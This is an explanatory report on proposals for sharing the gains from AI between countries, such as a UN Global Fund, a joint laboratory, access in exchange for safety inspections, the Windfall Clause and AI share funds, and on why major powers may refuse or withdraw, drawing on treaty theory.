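# International agreements to share the gains from AI, and why they may fail when major powers refuse or withdraw

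## What sharing AI gains between countries means

International AI benefit sharing means deliberately speeding up or widening other countries' access to the economic and social gains from artificial intelligence. A government might pay for computing power in a poorer country, a company might charge less for its chatbot there, or a group of states might set up a common fund. The idea has supporters with little else in common. A UN advisory body has called for it to promote development, Trump administration officials have argued for spreading American AI abroad to counter rivals' influence, and OpenAI's charter lists "broadly distributed benefits" as its first principle. However, most of the gains arise in the United States and China, and nobody can compel either country to share them.

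The definition follows *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (2025), a study by Dennis, Manning and colleagues from the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation. The word "deliberate" matters because AI also spreads through ordinary trade. In January 2025 people in most countries could already use ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, and anyone could download Meta's Llama models. An agreement is redundant if markets spread the gains unaided, a possibility that Dennis and colleagues take seriously. Their figures suggest that markets had not yet done so. A year of ChatGPT at $20 a month cost at least a fifth of the average annual income in a low-income country, and about a third of the world's people had no reliable internet connection. The price of using AI has been falling quickly, so it may become affordable without an agreement, but missing cables and power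 supplies seem likely to take longer to fix.

*AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2025) defines the term more narrowly, as fair distribution of AI's opportunities and gains "under conditions of safety", and counts keeping dangerous capabilities from spreading as one of its three pillars. Giving away a model that helps people build weapons would not be benefit sharing under this definition, though it would be under the broader one, despite the serious danger. If an agreement used the narrower wording, a state that withheld a model on safety grounds could claim to be complying.

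### Resources, access and money

Dennis and colleagues sort the options by what changes hands.

Countries can share the resources used to build AI: computing power ("compute"), data, skilled people, and knowledge of how to train a model. In the Aya project, for example, the AI company Cohere collected training data in dozens of languages that existing datasets covered poorly, and made it public. The usual model for sharing compute is CERN, the European physics laboratory, where states pool money for shared machines. Each of these resources is of little use without the others. Chips don't help a country whose engineers have left, and in 2022 reportedly only a fifth of the AI researchers trained in India stayed there.

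Sharing access means letting people abroad use finished AI systems, whether through an app, through an interface that connects the model to other software, or by downloading an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can copy and run. For example, between January 2020 and September 2023 the Export-Import Bank of the United States, a government lender that finances purchases of American goods, authorised nearly $8 million so that buyers in other countries could pay for American AI. The sum was very small, and it was also a way to promote American exports, which is part of why a government might find this form of sharing easy to support.

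The remaining option is to share the financial proceeds. Under the Windfall Clause, a proposal by Cullen O'Keefe and co-authors, AI companies would promise to donate part of any profits above a very high threshold, perhaps a noticeable fraction of world output. They would have to promise early, while the profits are hypothetical and giving them up costs nothing. OpenAI tried something similar by capping investors' returns and assigning anything above the cap to a non-profit. By early 2025, according to reports cited by Dennis and colleagues, it was planning to drop the arrangement to attract investors. Governments could instead tax AI profits and raise their aid budgets, or buy shares in AI companies and pay out the dividends abroad. Their record on aid gives little reason for optimism, since only five of 31 OECD countries (mostly rich economies) exceeded the UN target of 0.7% of national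 income in 2023.

These forms also differ in how easily the giver can take them back. A company can cut off an online service or a cloud account in a day, and a donor can skip the next payment. Nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it, so sharing one is the most durable of these forms, but also the hardest to correct if the model turns out to be dangerous.

### Why the motives pull apart

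Dennis and colleagues distinguish three reasons to share AI gains between countries. The first is economic growth in poorer countries, including help for workers whose jobs AI takes over. The second is technological self-determination, a country's ability to develop, adopt and regulate technology according to its own needs and without undue outside control. The third is geopolitical. A frontier AI state, meaning a country that hosts companies developing the most advanced general-purpose AI, may share to win allies, open markets for its firms, or persuade others to accept common safety rules.

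Such a state might offer a poorer country cheap models and cloud computing, on condition that the country's public services use no other supplier. The deal would increase the giver's influence and probably help the recipient's economy. But it would reduce the recipient's self-determination, because the recipient would depend on one foreign company and have less reason to build anything itself. Whether this is a good agreement depends on which motive for sharing one starts from. Dennis and colleagues point out that the giver may want the same leverage that worries the recipient.

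In a summary of the same study, Clare, Manning and Dennis note that cash gives recipients the most flexibility but may do little for countries that want a part in developing AI. Compute and training would serve those countries better, but a frontier AI state has more reason to refuse to share them, because they help create new competitors and spread tools that someone could misuse. If the recipient is itself close to the frontier, a credible promise of shared profits could persuade it to stop racing, since it would gain something even if it lost. In some formal models of competition, sharing technology can have the opposite effect, by bringing the lagging state close enough to the leader to make racing worthwhile.

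In *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025) doubt that the altruistic motives carry much weight in practice. They expect sharing to become another form of rivalry between Washington and Beijing, much like foreign aid, except that fewer middle-sized powers can offer an alternative supply. They also object that "sharing" may be a polite name for dependency. They base their forecast on how power works and on disappointing precedents in health and space, which doesn't show that a fair arrangement is impossible, but they do identify recipient countries as the ones who bear the risk. Dennis and colleagues similarly warn that if promises are broken, a country that has planned around foreign AI and then loses it may end up more vulnerable than if it had never received any.

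### The claim that the benefits belong to everyone

States may have a duty to share the gains from AI whether or not they want to. *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology* (Gabriel and Kasirzadeh, 2026) argues that everyone in the world is morally entitled to benefit materially from advanced technology, including AI, and not just to have the opportunity to benefit. Gabriel works at Google DeepMind, one of the companies that would have to share their gains.

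They offer five arguments for sharing the gains, none of which they consider decisive. The first is that people need technology to enjoy basic rights such as health and education, though this argument no longer applies once people's basic needs are met. The second is that developers could do enormous good at a comparatively small cost. The third is that people's prospects depend largely on where they were born, which nobody chooses. The fourth is that every invention draws on knowledge that people all over the world built up and still maintain. The fifth is that the rules of the world economy already work against poor countries, so those who profit from the rules have a duty to help put things right.

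Gabriel and Kasirzadeh accept that effort and investment may well entitle an inventor to more than other people get, and that a fair return keeps innovation going. They reject the stronger claim that inventors have an exclusive right to the rewards. They ask how one party's act of inventing something could oblige everybody else to stay away from it, particularly when so many others contributed. This seems a good answer to the claim that the world is owed nothing. It is much less help to a finance minister deciding how much to share, because they leave both the amount and the mechanism open and allow that ordinary market access will sometimes be enough. A moral claim also doesn't put any government under a legal duty to share, which would require an agreement between states.

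### Who holds the gains now

Whose agreement would matter most depends on where the companies, the computers and the profits are.

The large majority of AI developers' revenue goes to two American firms, OpenAI and Anthropic. Epoch AI's *An update on AI’s most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) estimates their combined revenue at about $105 billion a year in August 2026, up from $30 billion at the start of the year. Anthropic's part of that total is somewhat inflated relative to OpenAI's, because Anthropic counts the full price of sales through cloud platforms while OpenAI counts only its cut. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined.

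Compute shows a similar pattern. Epoch AI used customs and production records to trace where AI chips have gone since 2022, and found that 72% of their computing power is in the United States and about 10% is in China. Smuggling makes the Chinese figure less certain. *China's share of global computing capacity likely to reach 30% by 2030* (Li, 2026), in the state-run *Global Times*, reported that Wu Hequan of the Chinese Academy of Engineering put the US share at 46% and China's at 21%. Wu's estimate covers "global computing capacity", which may include much besides AI chips. By either estimate, the two countries together hold at least two-thirds of the total.

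Ownership of AI compute is even more concentrated. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's total at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*, though the underlying data don't include some owners.

AI developers' revenue has not yet produced profits. OpenAI and Anthropic together burn more than $30 billion a year, mostly on training, as The Decoder's *AI startup revenue hits 80 billion* reported in mid-2026. The large profits are made one step earlier in the supply chain. In the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, the chip designer Nvidia had net income of $65.3 billion on revenue of $115.8 billion, about 93% of it from data centres, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026). A scheme that took a share of profits from model developers alone would therefore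 raise little at present. One that included Nvidia could raise a great deal, but it would still need American consent.

Other governments do have some hold on the industry. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counts 5,427 data centres in the United States, more than ten times as many as in any other country, but a single Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip that goes into them. The Dutch firm ASML is a similar chokepoint for the machines that print chips. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) separates the country where a firm has its headquarters from the country where the work takes place. It records nine positions in the AI supply chain held by Swiss companies, but only one for production in Switzerland. Vietnam has the reverse pattern, with one position through its own firms and four on its territory. Neither headquarters nor production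 alone gives a government control. The United States is unusual in having both on a very large scale, so its consent matters most for money and for access to the leading American models, followed by China's.

### How an agreement begins, and how it ends

States can cooperate through non-binding declarations, which are quick to make and easy to drop. A binding treaty takes longer and goes through several stages.

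Governments first negotiate a treaty's text, and those that accept it sign. Signing mostly signals an intention to join. Under the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which codifies these rules, a signatory must not undermine the treaty's purpose in the meantime, but it does not have to carry out the treaty's obligations until it ratifies. Ratification is the domestic approval after which a signed treaty binds a state. In many countries it requires a vote in the legislature, where the majority may have changed since negotiations began.

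A benefit-sharing treaty enters into force once enough states have ratified it, and its negotiators decide what counts as enough. If they set a low number, the fund could open with many recipients and hardly any contributors. If they name particular states whose ratification is essential, any one of those states can block the treaty by not ratifying it. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 requires ratification by 44 named states, and a quarter of a century later it had still not entered into force.

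After that, members have to pay, usually every year. Many agreements create a multilateral body, an organisation of many states with its own rules, budget and staff, which can raise money in two ways. Assessed contributions are payments that members owe under an agreed scale. For the UN's regular budget, the General Assembly divides the bill mainly by countries' capacity to pay, and a member that falls two years behind can lose its vote in the Assembly. The UN has no other practical way to collect. Voluntary contributions are payments that a state or company chooses to make and may stop. They provide all the funding for UNICEF, the UN children's agency. Assessed contributions make budgets easier to plan, but a legislature may be reluctant to approve an open-ended bill. Countries can join more easily when contributions are voluntary, though donors often decide what their money pays for. Anyone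 designing the proposed Global Fund for AI, a UN-backed fund meant to give poorer countries a minimum of AI skills, data and computing power, faces the same choice.

Finally, a state can withdraw. Most treaties let members leave after giving notice, often a year in advance. A government can also formally remain a member but stop paying and attending meetings. The effect on a fund's staff and recipients may be much the same, so "withdrawal" here covers both.

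The United States holds the largest share of nearly everything that an AI agreement would distribute, and in 2025 and 2026 it announced its exit from dozens of international bodies. Can other countries build and maintain such an agreement if the states that hold the gains stay out or leave?

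## The proposed bodies and funds, and what each needs from states

How much an agreement depends on the United States and China varies with what it requires from them. A fund that takes donations can open without either country, though it may have little to spend. A laboratory meant to be the world's only builder of advanced AI needs both. Three other proposals fall between these extremes: a regulator that trades access for safety, a promise by companies to give away very large profits, and a fund that owns AI shares.

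### The Global Fund for AI

*Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), a report by the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI, made the proposal that has got furthest with governments, a fund "to put a floor under the AI divide". The fund would give every country a minimum ability to understand AI, adapt models to local needs and join international projects. The body's members served in a personal capacity, so their recommendation committed no government. In the month the report came out, UN members adopted the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding agreement on digital policy, and asked Secretary-General António Guterres for "innovative voluntary financing options". Limiting the request to voluntary options ruled out assessed contributions, which member states are required to pay, before anyone had drawn up a budget.

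Guterres replied in July 2025 with the United Nations' *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (A/79/966). It sorts countries into five tiers, from "AI nascent" (tier 0) to "AI developers" (tier 4), which train their own large models. The fund would mainly serve tier 0, where electricity and internet connections are unreliable and few people in government or business know much about AI. Most of these countries have no national AI strategy. In 2024, 84% of the least developed countries and 59% of all UN members lacked one. Private investors seldom put money into AI in tier 0 countries because the likely returns don't justify the risk, so the fund would give grants.

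The grants would pay for what the United Nations calls a "minimum irreducible" capacity: basic skills, computing power, data and models, along with a national strategy and ties to projects abroad. For one country, this might mean a national AI centre with a small cluster, cloud computing for larger jobs, and university courses. The proposed initial funding is $1 billion to $3 billion, enough to move a group of countries from tier 0 to tier 1 in two to four years. The UN counts 92 members as vulnerable because they are very poor, landlocked or small islands. If all 92 shared $3 billion equally, each would get about $33 million for the whole period. That would buy a lot of training and a modest amount of computing, but not enough for any of them to rival the frontier AI states.

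Other funds might serve the same purpose as the Global Fund. In early 2025 the Global AI Summit on Africa resolved to set up a fund of $60 billion, 20 times the upper figure for the Global Fund. But the United Nations found that several such announcements had no clear source of money. It also found that even if the African fund reached all 54 countries on the continent, 48 vulnerable states elsewhere might still get nothing.

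A steering committee would decide how to spend the money. Its members would include donors, UN agencies, representatives of the recipients and other interested parties, and independent technical panels would assess each project. The plan doesn't specify how many seats recipients would get. Donors would probably have the most influence however the seats were divided, because they could stop paying at any time. The fund might also have an end date and a plan for closing once it had met its goals, which could reassure finance ministries worried about paying indefinitely.

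Governments and charitable foundations would supply the core money. The United Nations also suggests that a consortium of large technology platforms donate between 0.01% and 0.05% of the value of relevant transactions. To raise $3 billion, the platforms would have to process $6 trillion of such transactions at the higher rate, or $30 trillion at the lower rate, which is about a quarter of the world's annual output. The model is Unitaid, a global health agency that has raised more than $2.5 billion since 2006 from a charge on airline tickets. The comparison is imperfect because governments such as France's make airlines collect that charge, whereas a technology company could leave the consortium if its profits fell.

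Two of the other financing options would be harder to abandon, or easier for a reluctant power to accept:

- Governments could sign legally binding pledges to pay over 10 to 20 years, and a treasury manager such as the World Bank could sell bonds against those pledges, so that the fund had the money at once. Gavi, an alliance that buys vaccines for poorer countries, nearly doubled its funding this way in the scheme's first five years. A new government would inherit the pledge along with its predecessor's other debts. The difficulty is getting a legislature to agree to it in the first place.
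- A creditor country could cancel part of a poor country's debt if the debtor spent an equivalent sum on AI. China, a very large lender to developing countries, could do this without paying a dollar into a UN fund. The debtor would still have to find the money at home, however, and would gain little if it was never going to repay the loan.

Neither option has moved beyond the proposal stage. In February 2026 Guterres told a summit in New Delhi that the target was $3 billion, the top of the earlier range. He called this "less than one per cent of the annual revenue of a single tech company", according to UN News' *From India, Guterres calls for $3 billion fund* (2026). Nvidia's latest reported revenue amounts to more than $3 billion every three days.

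The recommendations that would turn the target into a decision have been slow to arrive. On 6 July 2026, Guterres promised to submit them to the General Assembly "shortly" (*Secretary-General, at First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence, Stresses Safety, Human Rights*), and eleven days later in Shanghai he promised them "soon" (Guterres, 2026, *Secretary-General*). That month, the South Centre (2026), an intergovernmental organisation of developing countries, asked governments to establish the "proposed" fund. In late November, EconoTimes' *UN chief calls for global oversight of artificial intelligence* (2026) still described it only as something Guterres had proposed. Neither July speech mentions any money pledged, nor does the news coverage of the November summit in Barbados. Guterres is stepping down, and *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (Hickok,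 Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026) lists the fund among the initiatives his successor will have to take forward.

Governments responded much faster to a companion project, a UN-supported network of training and research centres. Nominating a centre costs a government much less than paying into a fund. By November the network had 27 centres across five regions, EconoTimes reported, and Guterres said China was among the countries that had nominated one.

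A smaller UN fund gives some idea of how much donors might offer. The Digital Cooperation Fund's *An Open, Free and Secure Digital Future for All* (2026) lists total commitments of $8.6 million by March 2026, after more than two years of fundraising. The largest single commitment was $2 million. The donors include Germany, Italy, Saudi Arabia, Singapore and the Gates Foundation, but not the American or Chinese governments. The Global Fund's target is about 350 times the smaller fund's total. The comparison is rough, because the smaller fund pays mostly for coordination and policy work and never sought billions, but it suggests that the Global Fund would need either a new kind of donor or much larger gifts from the usual ones.

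A majority in the General Assembly can't supply the money. UN members also disagree about AI even when little money is at stake. On 25 November 2026, a committee of the Assembly approved a Russian draft resolution on AI governance by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). The United States and the European Union objected to the text. Zambia abstained because nobody had secured the money for poorer countries to take a meaningful part in the next UN dialogue on AI.

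The Global Fund can still be created if the United States and China stay out, because no legislature has to ratify it and the General Assembly can endorse it over their objections. It fails at the next step, when it has to raise money. Even if Europe, the Gulf states and foundations financed it, the fund would buy most of its chips and cloud services from American companies, and the US government can require export licences for advanced chips.

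### A joint laboratory or buyer

A fund of this kind helps countries use AI that others have built. Under other proposals, states would work together to build AI, or at least to buy it.

In *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, Lewis Ho and colleagues (2023) described a Frontier AI Collaborative, a partnership of governments and companies that would develop or acquire advanced AI and distribute it to countries that would otherwise go without. Member states would help fund and run it, alongside companies and perhaps foundations. They compared it to Gavi, which pools money to get vaccines developed by others to people who couldn't afford them. They cautioned that a country with poor internet access and few trained people may get little out of an excellent model, and that spreading powerful models also spreads the harm people can do with them.

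Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed something far more drastic the same year in *Multinational AGI Consortium* (MAGIC). ("AGI" is artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people across most mental work.) MAGIC would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI, though companies could still build narrower systems. Its members would jointly fund and oversee one highly secure laboratory and ban such development everywhere else. They would also share the benefits among themselves, as part of what they got in return for giving up the right to build their own advanced AI. The main purpose was to prevent a catastrophe caused by AI that nobody can control. Hausenloy and co-authors deliberately did not address whether such a ban was politically feasible.

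MAGIC would work only if both the United States and China joined. If every other country joined without them, the members would have about 18% of the world's AI computing power, by the Epoch AI figures in the previous section, and American companies would own much of it. The ban would then apply only where the least AI development happens. If the United States joined and China did not, American companies would have to stop development while Chinese companies continued, which few American politicians would defend. The treaty would therefore have to require ratification by both countries before it took effect, and either could block it by not ratifying.

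The Collaborative could survive with fewer members because it doesn't depend on a ban. Its difficulty would be obtaining models to distribute. It could license an American model, but the company could end the contract or the US government could forbid the sale. It could adapt a Chinese open-weight model, which can't be taken back once released, but the developer might not release the next version. It could also train its own. Private investment in AI infrastructure approached half a trillion dollars in 2025, according to Guterres. If the Collaborative spent $3 billion a year, its budget would be less than 1% of that. It might do well on models for neglected languages or tropical diseases, but it probably couldn't keep up at the frontier.

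Later versions have dealt with the problem of consent in different ways. *A Narrow Path* (Miotti et al., 2024) keeps the single international laboratory, now called GUARD, and places it inside a larger treaty system with a safety commission and a tribunal. This design is more complete, but it requires even more from the same two states.

*Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (MacAskill and Hadshar, 2025) proposes a design meant to attract the United States. Intelsat was founded in 1964 to run communications satellites, and its members' votes depended on how much they invested. The United States began with about 61% of the ownership and votes, and its share fell as other countries joined. A similar AI project could offer the United States initial control, along with other countries' money and cooperation, while giving its partners a real stake and some say. This seems a more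 realistic offer than an equal vote for every state. However, almost everything would still need US consent, and China would have little reason to join as a junior shareholder.

### Access in return for safety

A regulator could reward safe behaviour with access to AI. The model is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked body that inspects nuclear sites to check that nobody is diverting material to weapons and helps countries use nuclear technology for power, medicine and farming. States that accept the inspections can expect help with these peaceful uses, though how well that promise has worked is a separate question.

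In May 2023 Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI wrote that the world would eventually need "something like an IAEA" for the most powerful AI. Their proposal covered inspections, audits and security standards, but not who would get the technology. Cullen O'Keefe's *Chips for Peace* (2024), whose title echoes the American "Atoms for Peace" programme of the 1950s, also addresses access. It proposes that the United States and its allies regulate their own frontier developers, share the benefits of safe AI with other countries, and cooperate to stop outsiders from undercutting them.

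*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would certify whole countries, not individual companies. It would check whether each government had adequate rules for AI developers and applied them. Members would refuse to import goods made with AI from uncertified countries, and could stop selling those countries specialised chips. Countries would comply to keep their export markets and chip supply, much as airports follow international aviation standards to keep receiving foreign flights.

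Member states would pay for the inspectors, probably through assessed contributions, because an agency that depends on voluntary contributions from the countries it inspects is in a weak position. A council of members would set the standards. States and companies that have the models, chips or cloud services would have to provide them to certified countries.

The nuclear bargain doesn't fit AI well. Most of the countries that accept full IAEA inspections don't have nuclear weapons, and they are also the ones that receive the help. In AI, the most dangerous systems are in the frontier AI states, so inspections would mostly fall on countries that already have access to advanced models. An offer of cheap models would matter much more to Kenya than to the United States, which has no need of it. A frontier AI state might instead gain assurance about its rivals, or a promise by other countries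 not to build dangerous systems. If it doesn't value these enough to admit inspectors, the agency will end up certifying countries that have hardly any frontier AI to inspect.

The agency must also be able to withdraw access for unsafe conduct, or a country could collect the reward and then break the rules. This favours cloud accounts and online services over open-weight models. But the main supplier of those services could also cut them off in a trade dispute.

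A state that stays outside a safety regime could do more harm than one that stays outside the Global Fund. A rich country that gives nothing to a fund leaves it smaller, but a frontier AI state outside a safety regime can offer its own models without requiring inspections, and governments that find the rules burdensome can switch to them. Both frontier AI states would have to take part, or at least refrain from competing in this way. The agreement would almost certainly need ratification, because inspectors need legal powers on a member's territory. The IAEA's statute required 18 ratifications, including at least three from a list of five countries with nuclear expertise, and a similar list for AI would be very short.

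The United States currently opposes the idea. At a Security Council meeting in September 2026, Michael Kratsios, who advises the White House on science, said that talks between countries about AI must not turn into "global governance". China took the opposite position, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). The Center also describes a narrow deal between the two countries on AI incidents, so Washington doesn't object to every agreement about safety, but it does object to anything resembling a world regulator, which this proposal requires.

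Other governments are still asking for both oversight of AI and access to computing power. At the Barbados summit in November, Guterres urged states to agree within a year on a framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that participants also proposed regional pools of graphics processors, the chips that run AI, to give every country a basic level of computing power. In that account, access to the chips does not depend on compliance with the framework. Separating them is easier on poorer countries, but it removes the incentive to comply that makes the IAEA model attractive.

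### The Windfall Clause

Companies might commit to sharing the gains from AI even if governments won't. *The Windfall Clause* (Cullen O'Keefe, Peter Cihon and colleagues, 2020) proposed that they make a binding promise to give away part of their profits above a threshold. The threshold is a share of world output, so it would rise as the world economy grew. In the paper's example schedule, as in an income tax, each rate applies only to the profit within its band. The last column applies the schedule to a company with annual profits of 2% of world output, taking world output as roughly $120 trillion.

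| Annual profit as a share of world output | Rate on profit within the band | Owed by a company earning 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% | Nothing |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% | $10.8 billion |
| 1% to 10% | 20% | $240 billion |
| Above 10% | 50% | Nothing |

The company would have made $2.4 trillion and would owe about $251 billion, or 0.209% of world output. That is a little over 10% of its profit, but more than all the official aid that rich countries gave in 2024, which was about $212 billion. Nearly all of the $251 billion would be owed on profit above 1% of world output. A company with profits just below that threshold, at $1.2 trillion, would owe less than $11 billion.

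The schedule is only an illustration, and signatories could choose a steeper one. As written, it would raise very little today. OpenAI and Anthropic together spend more than they earn, so they would owe nothing. Nvidia is profitable, but it sells chips and isn't the kind of company the clause is mainly meant to cover. If it earned its latest quarterly profit of $65.3 billion every quarter, it would owe about $1.4 billion a year, a little under half of the Global Fund's target.

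The promise is meant to attract companies partly because it costs them little at first. Suppose a company's directors think it has a one-in-a-thousand chance of earning 2% of world output in some future year. Its expected payment for that year is about $250 million, and less after allowing for the delay. In return, the company gets goodwill now from staff, customers and politicians who worry about one company becoming too rich. Under American company law, shareholders can sue directors who give the company's money away, but O'Keefe and colleagues concluded that courts would probably allow the promise because directors have wide discretion over charitable gifts that could benefit the business.

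The promise would be hard to enforce if the company succeeded, because keeping it would then cost hundreds of billions of dollars and the company could afford excellent lawyers. It might move profits into an affiliate that never signed, or spend them on expansion so that it had little profit to report. A contract with an independent trust that could sue for the money would be stronger than a public statement, but the trust would still have to win in the courts of the company's home country.

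The clause can take effect without any state joining or ratifying anything, so it depends less on diplomacy than the other four proposals do. Governments could still block it. A country whose company earns trillions of dollars will want that money for its own citizens, particularly if AI has taken some of their jobs. It can tax the profits before they reach the trust, and it could also restrict large transfers abroad. One such law could stop the clause from working just as the payments became large. A Chinese company's promise would depend at least as much on Beijing's approval.

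The Windfall Clause also leaves open who would decide how to spend the money. If the companies chose the board, the spending would look like private charity on a scale few governments would be comfortable with, but letting states choose it would bring back the disputes over seats and votes that the clause otherwise avoids. The money might go to poor countries, individuals or global projects such as disease control. The Global Fund for AI could be one channel for it, if that fund exists by then.

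### A public fund that owns AI shares

A promise to give away profits depends on the company's willingness to pay, but a shareholder has a stronger legal position. If a public fund owned shares in the leading AI companies on behalf of poorer countries, it would gain with other investors when the companies did well, and the companies could not easily pay other holders of the same shares while leaving it out.

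The best-known funds and proposals are national. Norway invests its oil revenue in shares around the world, owns about 1.5% of the shares in all listed companies, and aims to spend only the expected return, about 3% of the fund a year. In *Moore's Law for Everything* (2021), Sam Altman suggested that large companies in the United States transfer shares worth 2.5% of their market value each year to an "American Equity Fund", which would pay every adult citizen. An international fund would also pay people or governments abroad, but no government has a detailed plan for one.

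Nick Bostrom's *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025) argues for letting people and governments worldwide buy shares in the companies that develop the most advanced AI. Ownership would spread through ordinary markets and existing company law, with no new international body. The obvious objection is that shares go to people with money, so a poor farmer in Malawi could not take part unless somebody bought shares for her.

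To pay out $3 billion a year at Norway's 3% rate, the fund would need $100 billion of shares. If donors had $100 billion, many recipients would rather have it now. Waiting makes sense only if AI shares rise much faster than other investments, which nobody can promise. EconoTimes reported in November 2026 that Anthropic's shares had fallen by about 12%, to near their initial offering price. A company that loses money is unlikely to pay dividends, so for some years the fund would have to sell shares to pay anyone. Buying shares across the supply chain, including in chip designers and cloud companies, would reduce the risk and bring in some income sooner.

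Governments or foundations would provide the fund's starting capital, or companies might donate shares. Professional managers would choose the investments, and a board of contributors and recipients would set the payout rules. The payments could go to governments, based on population and income, or directly to individuals. Voting rights are harder to settle, because a fund that used its votes might influence how companies treat poorer countries, but a passive one would alarm the US government less.

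What the fund needs from the United States depends on how it gets its shares. If it buys them on the stock market, the US government doesn't have to join, and small passive stakes seldom attract a security review. If it receives them free through a levy like Altman's, Congress has to pass the levy and then agree to send part of the proceeds abroad, which is a lot to ask. Even if the fund bought its shares on the market, the United States could tax the dividends or freeze the assets. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a tax bill that would have raised taxes on investors from countries whose taxes it considered unfair to American companies. Congress dropped the measure before the bill became law, but it shows how exposed foreign owners can be. Shares in Chinese companies carry a similar risk, because Beijing controls foreign ownership and the movement of money out of the country.

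The table compares the five proposals on where the money comes from, whether legislatures have to ratify anything, and what happens if the frontier AI states do not take part.

| Proposal | Source of money | Ratification | Dependence on the United States or China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global Fund for AI | Voluntary gifts from governments, foundations and companies | Not needed, though long-term pledges may need a vote in parliament | Can open without either, but may stay nearly empty; relies on American chips and cloud services |
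| Joint laboratory or buyer | Member states, with companies or foundations in some versions | Needed for MAGIC; a looser partnership could do without | MAGIC needs both from the start; the Collaborative needs a supplier of models or a very large budget |
| Access in return for safety | Members' contributions for inspection; access from states and companies that have the technology | Almost certainly needed | Needs both, because an outsider can offer access without inspections |
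| Windfall Clause | Very large future profits of companies that sign | Not needed | Needs companies based there to sign, and their governments not to tax or block the payments |
| Fund that owns AI shares | Starting capital from governments or foundations, or donated shares; later dividends and sales | Not needed to buy shares; a levy paid in shares needs national law | Can buy without either joining, but both can tax, restrict or freeze its holdings |

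## Why a leading AI state may refuse to join, or leave later

A state joins an agreement, and stays in it, only if membership leaves it better off than staying out, a condition called the participation constraint. An agreement between states has to meet this condition every year, while a private contract has to meet it only when the parties sign, because a court can make a party pay if it later becomes unwilling.

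### No court can make a state pay

In *International Cooperation and the International Commons* (1999), the economist Scott Barrett described treaties as voluntary in two senses. No state has to sign or ratify one, and nobody can reliably force a state that has done so to comply. The International Court of Justice can put pressure on governments, but no institution has the power to compel them.

A state can also leave lawfully by giving notice, so Barrett treated keeping states in an agreement as a harder problem than getting them to comply. The worst thing a member of a fund can do is pay nothing, which is what non-members do. An incentive strong enough to keep a state from leaving is therefore strong enough to make it pay, but penalties for late payment achieve little if the state can leave.

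States carry out most of what they promise in treaties. This may be because a government that breaks one agreement will find it harder to negotiate the next, or because governments sign only what they would have been happy to do anyway. Barrett found both explanations incomplete, because neither adequately accounts for states that stay out. If the second explanation is even partly right, we can infer little from this record about a treaty that asks for a noticeable share of a country's AI gains.

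### Why large agreements tend to ask for little

In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994), Barrett modeled what states can achieve together when no outsider enforces the deal. In both of his models, a treaty did little good if many countries shared the resource, because countries could free ride, benefiting from others' efforts without contributing.

Suppose, for example, that every tonne of pollution cut anywhere is worth $1 to each country, and that cutting *q* tonnes costs a country *q*²/2 dollars, so each extra tonne costs more than the last. A country acting alone cuts one tonne. Members of an agreement take each other's benefits into account, so in a group of four each member cuts four tonnes. If one leaves, it goes back to cutting one tonne, and the other three cut three each.

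| Members | Total cut before and after one leaves | What the leaver saves | What the leaver loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9 tonnes, then 5 | $4 | $4 |
| 4 | 16 tonnes, then 10 | $7.50 | $6 |
| 10 | 100 tonnes, then 82 | $49.50 | $18 |

In some models of environmental agreements, a country gains nothing by leaving a group of three, but it gains by leaving a group of four and gains much more by leaving a group of ten, even though all ten would be better off if everyone stayed. *Testing the free-rider hypothesis in climate policy* (2022) gives two and three as the stable sizes for a model of this kind. *Formation of international environmental agreements and payoff allocation* (Grabisch, Parilina and colleagues, 2026) reviews three decades of this research and reports similar stable sizes, typically two or three members and at most four under another common assumption about costs and benefits.

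An agreement can have many more members if it asks less of them, because they then have less to gain by leaving. Barrett contrasted treaties that are "narrow but deep" with those that are "broad but shallow". Barrett pointed out in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (2008) that all but four states had by then joined the UN's framework convention on climate change, and all of them complied with it, but it didn't require anyone to cut emissions. The Kyoto Protocol did require cuts, averaging about 5% for industrialised countries. The United States stayed out, and in 2005 Canada, which had joined, was about 30% above its target.

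Barrett's counterexample is the World Trade Organization (WTO). In 2002 the United States put tariffs on imported steel, and the WTO ruled against them. The European Union then prepared tariffs on politically sensitive goods, such as citrus fruit from Florida, and President George W. Bush lifted the steel tariffs before the European ones took effect. The United States never considered leaving. WTO members get low tariffs that they can deny to outsiders, but no group of countries can keep the benefit of a cooler climate to itself.

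### What a frontier AI state gets in return

Sharing AI gains is harder than cutting emissions in one respect. In the example above, a country that cuts a tonne gets $1 of the benefit itself, so it makes some cuts even when acting alone. A government that sends $1 billion of its AI gains abroad is $1 billion poorer unless it gets something in return. Barrett saw a similar difficulty in the agreement on the ozone layer, where the hard part became getting rich countries to pay the poorer ones to take part.

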